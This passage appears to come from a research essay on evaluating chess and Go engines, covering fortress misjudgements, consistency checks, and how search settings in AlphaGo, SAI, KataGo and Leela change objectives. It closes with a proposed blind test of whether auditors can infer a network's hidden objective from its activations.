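The researchers also recorded how a web version of Stockfish, which is weaker than the full program, evaluated variations of the best-known puzzle. All the positions below are draws. The pieces are Black's, and the lead accounts for both sides' pawns.

| Black's pieces | Black's lead in points | Stockfish's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Three rooks, one bishop | 19 | Correct |
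| Three rooks, two bishops | 22 | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop | 23 | Correct |
| Three rooks, three bishops | 25 | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks, two bishops | 26 | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, three extra pawns | 26 | Correct |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, four extra pawns | 27 | Wrong |

The number of bishops predicts Stockfish's errors better than the size of the material advantage does. Each extra bishop adds material but also gives Black many more moves to try, so the search takes longer to rule them all out. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that engines misjudge positions once the material advantage passes a certain limit, but this doesn't quite fit, because Stockfish was wrong with a lead of 22 points and right with leads of 23 and 26.

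Testing whether extra material misleads the evaluation itself would require reading the value head's output without search. The blocked position with one, four and nine bishops would suit this test because its true value is 0 each time, while White's material lead grows from 3 to 12 to 27 points.

### Three explanations for a wrong evaluation

A value network might misjudge a fortress because it uses material as a proxy, giving it weight even where it cannot affect the result. It might instead lack experience, if self-play rarely produced such positions. Or it might have too little capacity, so that a network of its size and depth could not compute the answer however many examples it saw. These explanations predict different patterns of errors:

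| Test | Material proxy | Rare training data | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the errors | Towards the side with more material | No fixed direction | No fixed direction |
| Common endings where material misleads | Errors remain | Few errors | Errors only where the calculation is complex |
| Useless extra pieces | The estimate rises with each piece | Errors grow only as the position becomes less familiar | Little effect |
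| More training games from such positions | Errors fall | Errors fall | Errors remain |
| A larger network with the same training games | Little effect | Little effect | Errors fall |

AlphaZero improved after it trained on the puzzles, which suggests that limited capacity did not cause its earlier failures on those positions. Leela's policy head is accurate in small endings, and this is evidence that the network does not rely on a crude material proxy in familiar positions, at least when choosing moves. Both results are consistent with the networks misjudging positions that were rare in their training data, which would also explain why AlphaZero failed on unfamiliar kinds of fortress.

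Networks don't always fail on unfamiliar positions, though. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a chess transformer on positions unlike its training data and found evidence of compositionality, the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways. This ability may help a network handle a strange position, but in a fortress the familiar patterns may lead to the wrong answer.

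The rarity of fortresses in the training data and the use of material as a proxy for winning can also combine to produce errors. Suppose that in self-play, a side with a 12-point lead wins 95% of the time and draws the rest. A network that detects nothing unusual about a blocked position would minimise its expected error by outputting 0.95. It would then be accurate in training but badly overrate the side with more material in fortresses. On ordinary games it would be nearly indistinguishable from a network that tracked winning everywhere, as with the two evaluators that mostly agree.

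Leela undervalued a winning position in a puzzle from *Chess AI*. The side to move is behind in material but can force checkmate. After searching 60 million positions, Leela gave it at most a 5.9% chance of winning. The search spent 92.5% of its effort on a different first move and 7.4% on the winning one, partly because the policy head gave the winning move half the probability of the other. The winning line also includes a further sacrifice, whose value becomes apparent only when the search reaches the mate. This is a single puzzle, and it was already famous for defeating engines.

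Limited capacity most plausibly explains errors in positions that depend on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. In some endings, the player who runs out of safe moves first loses, so one spare move can change the result. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position of this kind where Leela's policy head gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%. The value head gave a 90.3% chance of winning after the correct move. The network could therefore evaluate the correct move well even though its policy head gave another move a higher probability, which is evidence against a general lack of capacity. A single example can't show how reliably the value head handles parity, though. In Go, networks may misjudge encircling groups because their way of counting fails for rings, which would be a limit of the architecture more than of the training data.

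### Consistency checks where nobody knows the result

Tablebases and fortresses cover a small part of chess. In other positions, researchers can still find some errors by checking whether a network's estimates are consistent. If two positions must have the same true value and the network gives them different values, at least one estimate is wrong.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* applied four such checks to Leela, with a search of 400 positions. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights does not change the position's value for the player to move, and neither does swapping the two sides' pieces along with the turn. Playing the only legal move should leave the evaluation the same after allowing for the change of turn, and much the same is true of the engine's recommended move. The table gives the share of cases in which the two estimates differed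 by more than a given amount, on Leela's scale from −1 to 1.

| Check | Cases | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or mirrored board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but sometimes serious. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move allowed White to force mate, and Leela's estimate for Black fell to 0% after it was played.

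Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved boards to cause contradictions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Average accuracy on ordinary positions is therefore a poor guide to how badly an evaluator can fail when someone looks for its weaknesses. Stockfish also failed some checks of every kind.

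Consistency checks can expose errors, but most don't show whether a network estimates the result or counts material. A network that counted material perfectly would pass every rotation and swapping check, because neither changes the balance of pieces. It would also pass the check on positions with a single legal move, unless that move was a capture or a promotion. Forced captures are therefore the most useful cases, because they change the material count but should hardly change a good estimate of the result.

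### A test with matched positions

The published evidence covers Leela's moves in small endings and engines' evaluations of fortresses after search. Nobody seems to have published a large test of the raw value head on positions with the same material but different exact results, although the tablebases needed for such a test are free.

The test would use pairs of positions with identical piece counts, one won for White and the other drawn, so an evaluation that only counts material gives both the same value. In one such pair, White is to move with a king on g5 and a pawn on h5 against a black king on h8. White wins with a bishop on d2, because it can drive the black king out of the dark corner square, but only draws if the bishop is on d3.

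For each pair, the researcher would check whether the value head gives the won position a higher estimate. Counting material would do no better than chance, or 50%. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 55% would be clearly better than chance.

The pairs should come from many kinds of ending, including blocked positions from the partial eight-piece tables. The researcher would use a network trained on game results that were not corrected with tablebases, and would count how often each kind of ending occurred in its training games. Playing many self-play games from each position would also help separate errors from accurate predictions of the network's own results.

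A linear probe for the true result could then show whether the network holds information that the value head doesn't use. The researcher would train it on some families of endings, such as those with rooks, and test it on others, such as those with bishops. Otherwise, the probe might just learn a rule for one ending. Probes on the raw input and on an untrained network would serve as controls. With invented scores, where 50% is guessing, the results might be:

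| Value head | Probe for the true result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | The estimate tracks the result beyond material |
| 55% | 90% | The network contains the information, but the value head hardly uses it |
| 55% | 55% | The network lacks the information or holds it in a form that a linear probe can't read |

If both scores were low, the researcher could train the network further on games with these endings. Improvement on new endings of the same kind would suggest that such endings had been too rare in the original training data. If the errors remained, the researcher could train a larger network on the same games to test whether capacity was the problem.

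A score well above 50% would show that the network does more than count material, but the network might still give material too much weight. To test this, a researcher could add useless pieces to fortresses, first to one side only and then equally to both. Both changes make the position stranger, but only the first changes the material balance. If the estimate moved towards the side with the extra pieces in the first case and stayed near a draw in the second, unfamiliarity alone would not explain the error.

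## What changes inside when the objective changes

If an investigator can read a network's objective, networks with different objectives should differ in ways the investigator can find. Developers of Go and chess programs have several times changed what their programs play for and published what they did, so the correct answers are known in these cases. But they mostly changed the search, not the network's estimate of the result.

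### AlphaGo's narrow wins

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explaining that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win. Every game in the match against Lee Sedol a year earlier had ended in resignation, so there were no final scores to show this.

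One narrow win is weak evidence, since a close game can end that way whatever the players want. AlphaGo's endgame moves say more. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, point to moves in its published games that were worse than the alternatives, and blame a reward that covers only winning and losing. They model the chance of winning as

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead))

where the lead is the expected final margin in points and β measures how certain that margin is. Suppose β is 0.5 and a careless move costs two points:

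| Expected lead | Chance of winning before | Chance of winning after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 62% | 38% |
| 20 points | 99.995% | 99.988% |

In the close game, the move lowers the probability of winning by 24 percentage points. With a 20-point lead, the drop is less than 0.01 percentage points. That is probably smaller than the network's errors, so the search has almost no basis for avoiding the move.

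An observer who knew nothing about the training could infer a lot about a program's objective from its endgames. A program that plays them precisely when the score is close and loosely when it is far ahead is not maximising its margin. But this evidence comes from the program's behaviour and doesn't require looking inside the network.

### One network with two objectives

Morandin and colleagues built SAI, a program whose network outputs the lead and β instead of a single value. The training target was still only who won. But they restarted some training games from the middle, changing the compensation points so that the network rated the position even, and estimating the size of the lead then helped it predict the winner. On a 7×7 board, its estimates for finished and nearly finished positions were typically within half a point of the true margin. An accurate score estimate is therefore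 poor evidence that a program plays to maximize its score.

They then changed the objective without retraining. In the most extreme setting, the search estimates the current lead, say 20 points, and evaluates all later positions as if the opponent had 20 extra points. The game always looks level, so every point affects the estimated chance of winning. With the same β of 0.5, the careless move now lowers the value from 50% to 27%.

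The researchers tested this on a 9×9 board with three strong networks, over 400 games per setting. These are the averages when the strong networks had White:

| Opponent | Wins, normal search | Average winning margin | Wins, playing for points | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 69.2% | 8.9 | 43.8% | 15.5 |
| A somewhat weaker network | 90.2% | 9.2 | 52.5% | 18.7 |
| A much weaker network | 97.2% | 7.5 | 80.8% | 31.2 |

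The margins include only games that the strong networks won, so they could rise just because narrow wins turned into losses. Against the weakest opponent, that could raise the average from 7.5 to about 9 at most, so nearly all of the increase must come from playing differently.

Because the weights are identical in both settings, every probe, ablation and steering experiment on the network would give the same result whether the program plays to win or for points. The reversed line in AlphaZero's search code was a hypothetical example of this, but here researchers ran the games.

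The two objectives can also alternate. With a milder setting, the strong networks won 51% of their games as White against themselves. They won 60% when the search used that setting only at winning chances above 70%, and their margins were still about 8 points above normal. A study limited to close positions would therefore show only a program that plays to win.

### KataGo's score term

KataGo pursues both aims at once. Wu gives the utility of finishing x points ahead as

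u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, x₀ is the lead the network expects when the search begins, and c sets how much the score matters. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that.

Suppose KataGo predicts a 20-point win on a full-size board and evaluates a move that gives up two points. Ignoring uncertainty about the score, the second term falls from 0 to −0.027, equivalent to losing 1.3 percentage points of winning chance. In the AlphaGo example, the same mistake made a difference of less than 0.01. Because the arctan curve flattens out, a gain over the expected score can add at most 0.4, equivalent to 20 percentage points of winning chance.

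According to KataGo's project description, the score term helps the program play well in handicap games when far behind and reduces slack endgame play when winning. In the forum post *KataGo new run*, the program's author, lightvector (2020), calls KataGo "partly but not completely score maximizing" and warns that it may still lean towards safe or aggressive moves depending on who is ahead. These are a developer's impressions, so they carry less weight than SAI's match results.

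KataGo's training changed too. For the ownership predictions, Wu added this term to the loss:

ownership loss = −w × Σ o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

The sum runs over every point l and both players p. The target o is 1 if the player owns the point at the end of the game, 0.5 if the players share it and 0 otherwise. ô is the network's prediction and w is a weight. Similar terms cover the final score. Wu added these terms to speed up learning. If a game was lost because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, whereas the ownership target locates the error in that corner.

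Wu measured the benefit of the ownership and score targets by training a version without them for about two days. It ended 190 Elo points weaker and needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Without a score output, the search presumably could not compute the score term either, so the comparison may combine the effect of removing the targets from training with the effect of losing that term in the search.

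An auditor should find ownership and score in a very readable form in this network's activations, but could not infer from this that KataGo plays for points, because these targets would speed up learning even if c were zero. The win/loss output is trained only on the game's result, and taken by itself it suggests a program that plays only to win. The auditor would find the number 0.4 in the search settings.

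The score term does affect one part of the network, the policy head. KataGo's training games come from searches that use the combined utility, and the policy head learns from those searches' visit counts, so it should favour moves that gain points even when the game is already won. Such positions occur because KataGo never resigns its training games, although Wu kept as few as 10% of the most one-sided ones for training. An auditor could test for this preference by comparing the policy heads of KataGo and Leela Zero on endgames that one side is winning easily, where the best move gains two points and the others gain none.

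### Slow wins and the price of a draw

AlphaZero gets no extra reward for winning quickly, and this sometimes led to odd moves. When Tomašev and colleagues trained it on a version of chess in which players may capture their own pieces, about 1% of these self-captures were of the queen, mostly for no reason and in positions that were already winning. This fits a system for which material is only a means to winning.

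Leela is also slow to finish won games. In a TalkChess thread, *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, one user suggested changing the objective to give 1 point for a win in 100 moves, 1.1 for a win in 90 and 1.2 for a win in 80, so that Leela would learn to mate sooner.

Leela Chess Zero's developers kept the reward and added an output, the "moves left head." *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) explains that it predicts how much longer the game will last, and that the search can use this prediction to choose the shorter of two wins. This preference for speed is small and applies only when one side is clearly ahead. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the default settings adjust a position's value by at most 0.03 (1.5 percentage points of expected score), and only when the value is above 0.80 (an expected score of 90%) or below −0.80.

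The developers also hoped to use this output when generating training games, so that the network would learn to avoid aimless moves even if the search later did not use the output. As with KataGo's score term, the policy head would then learn a preference that began in the search.

Draws show another way to change the objective after training. Leela's older single value always counted a draw as half a win, as Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) points out. With the separate outputs, W, D and L, the user can choose what a draw is worth:

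value for White = W − L + d × D

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes the setting d, which is the value of a draw. Ordinary chess has d = 0. Armageddon chess, in which a draw counts as a loss for White, has d = −1. If the network outputs 39.5% wins, 32.4% draws and 28.1% losses, the value is 0.11 under ordinary scoring and −0.21 under Armageddon scoring.

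The same release added "contempt", which adjusts the three probabilities for a difference in strength between the players. Contempt changes a prediction, while the draw setting changes what the engine plays for, yet both can lead to the same move. Here is an invented choice between a quiet move and a sharp one, with the chances of a win, draw and loss:

| Setting | Quiet move | Sharp move | Choice |
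|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20/80/0, value 0.20 | 45/20/35, value 0.10 | Quiet |
| A draw counts as a loss | 20/80/0, value −0.60 | 45/20/35, value −0.10 | Sharp |
| The opponent is weaker | 30/70/0, value 0.30 | 60/20/20, value 0.40 | Sharp |

An auditor who saw only the sharp move could not tell whether the engine gave draws a low value or modeled its opponent as weak. A better test offers a choice between a certain draw and a gamble that wins 5% of the time, even against a weak player, and otherwise loses. Only the engine with the changed draw setting should gamble. The same ambiguity arises in SAI, whose search played for points because it treated a won game as level.

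The developers report that the draw setting had no big effect on which openings Leela chose. The new adjustments leave the policy head unchanged, so the developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions to get the intended result.

One Leela test run, T71.5, built a different objective into training by using only Armageddon games. Its networks learned on the same board and with the same legal moves as ordinary Leela networks, so comparing the two sets of activations would be an easy first experiment if the files survive.

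### Chess under altered rules

Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch under nine altered sets of rules. For each, they estimated piece values in the same way as for ordinary chess. These are some of the values in pawns:

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemating the opponent wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
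| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawns move only one square at a time | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Piece values can change a great deal even when the objective is still checkmate. The biggest shifts come from rules that make pawns more mobile. When pawns can move sideways, for example, a knight's value falls from about three pawns to fewer than two.

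Only the stalemate variant changes what counts as a win without changing the legal moves. Its knight and bishop are worth almost exactly the same as in the variant where pawns move one square at a time. Its rook has the lowest value in the first four rows, perhaps because values are measured in pawns and an extra pawn now wins more endings. A reader could not identify the row with the new objective from these values alone.

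The values come from game results, not from inside the networks. Tomašev and colleagues also used the KL divergence to compare the policy heads over the first ten moves by each side. The distance from ordinary chess was 2.6 for the stalemate rule, 5.2 for self-capture and 24.2 for sideways pawns. The 2.6 could be partly due to chance. The first two of McGrath and colleagues' four ordinary training runs differed by about 3.2 at a single move, Black's third in the Ruy Lopez, though a comparison like Tomašev and colleagues' would weight that figure by how often games reach the position. A second run on ordinary chess would have shown how much two networks with the same objective differ.

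Kramnik, who studied the games, found that changing the stalemate rule hardly affects openings and middlegames and matters mostly in certain endings. In one such ending, White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black has a king on e8, and White is to move. White can keep the pawn only by moving the king to e6, which leaves Black without a legal move. The position is a draw in ordinary chess and a win for White under the altered rule, so an ideal value head outputs 0 for the ordinary network and 1 for the other.

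An auditor who suspected something about stalemate could settle the question with a few positions like this. Without that suspicion, they would have little reason to try them, and the usual list of concepts (material, mobility, king safety) would not help. Watching games would help, since 37.2% of decisive games under the altered rule ended in stalemate, partly because AlphaZero often stalemated an opponent it could have checkmated.

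### A blind test

In all these cases, the differences appeared in moves, game results or the networks' outputs. The developers and researchers did not compare the activations of networks trained for different objectives. A blind test could compare them and measure whether access to the activations helps people identify an objective they do not already know.

Small-board Go would suit it. Morandin and colleagues trained superhuman 9×9 players on two PCs with entry-level graphics cards. On the full board, KataGo needed seven and a half days, or roughly 200 GPU-days, to reach superhuman strength. An organiser could train 20 networks with the same design, each from its own random start, and draw each one's objective at random from a list like this:

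| Hidden objective | What would distinguish it from simply winning |
|---|---|
| Win | – |
| Finish with the largest possible margin | The value falls when a winning side wastes a point |
| Win by at least ten points | The value changes most around a ten-point lead |
| Win, with a bonus for each captured stone | The value depends on captures that do not affect the score |
| Win, with a bonus for speed | The value of a won position depends on how long the game will last |

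The objective should determine both the search and the value head's training target. If it changed only the search, the relevant part of the networks might not differ. The organiser would withhold the training records and the search code.

Three groups of auditors would then work separately. The first would see only games. The second could also run the network on any position and read its outputs, and the third could examine and change the activations as well. The comparison between the second and third groups matters most, because an auditor with full access might succeed just by choosing good positions and reading the value output. If both groups identified 15 of the 20 networks, access to the activations would not have improved the result.

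Guessing among five objectives gets four networks right on average, and eight or more only about 3% of the time. Some networks would share an objective, so that auditors can be checked for false alarms. Auditors who look for a difference between two networks will find one, as the Ruy Lopez runs show, and they should be able to say when it is unrelated to the objective.

A list of five candidates makes the task much easier than auditing an unknown system. The auditors should therefore first work without the list and submit a rule that assigns a reward to any finished game. The organiser would apply each rule to finished games on which the candidates differ, and measure how well it matches the true reward. The auditors would see the list and choose from it only afterwards.

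The auditors should also have no other Go engine to consult, because an evaluator stronger than anyone else's would leave them without a comparable one. The organiser could add a few pairs of programs that use the same network with different search settings, as SAI did. For these pairs, an auditor who has only the network should answer that the program's objective can't be determined from it.
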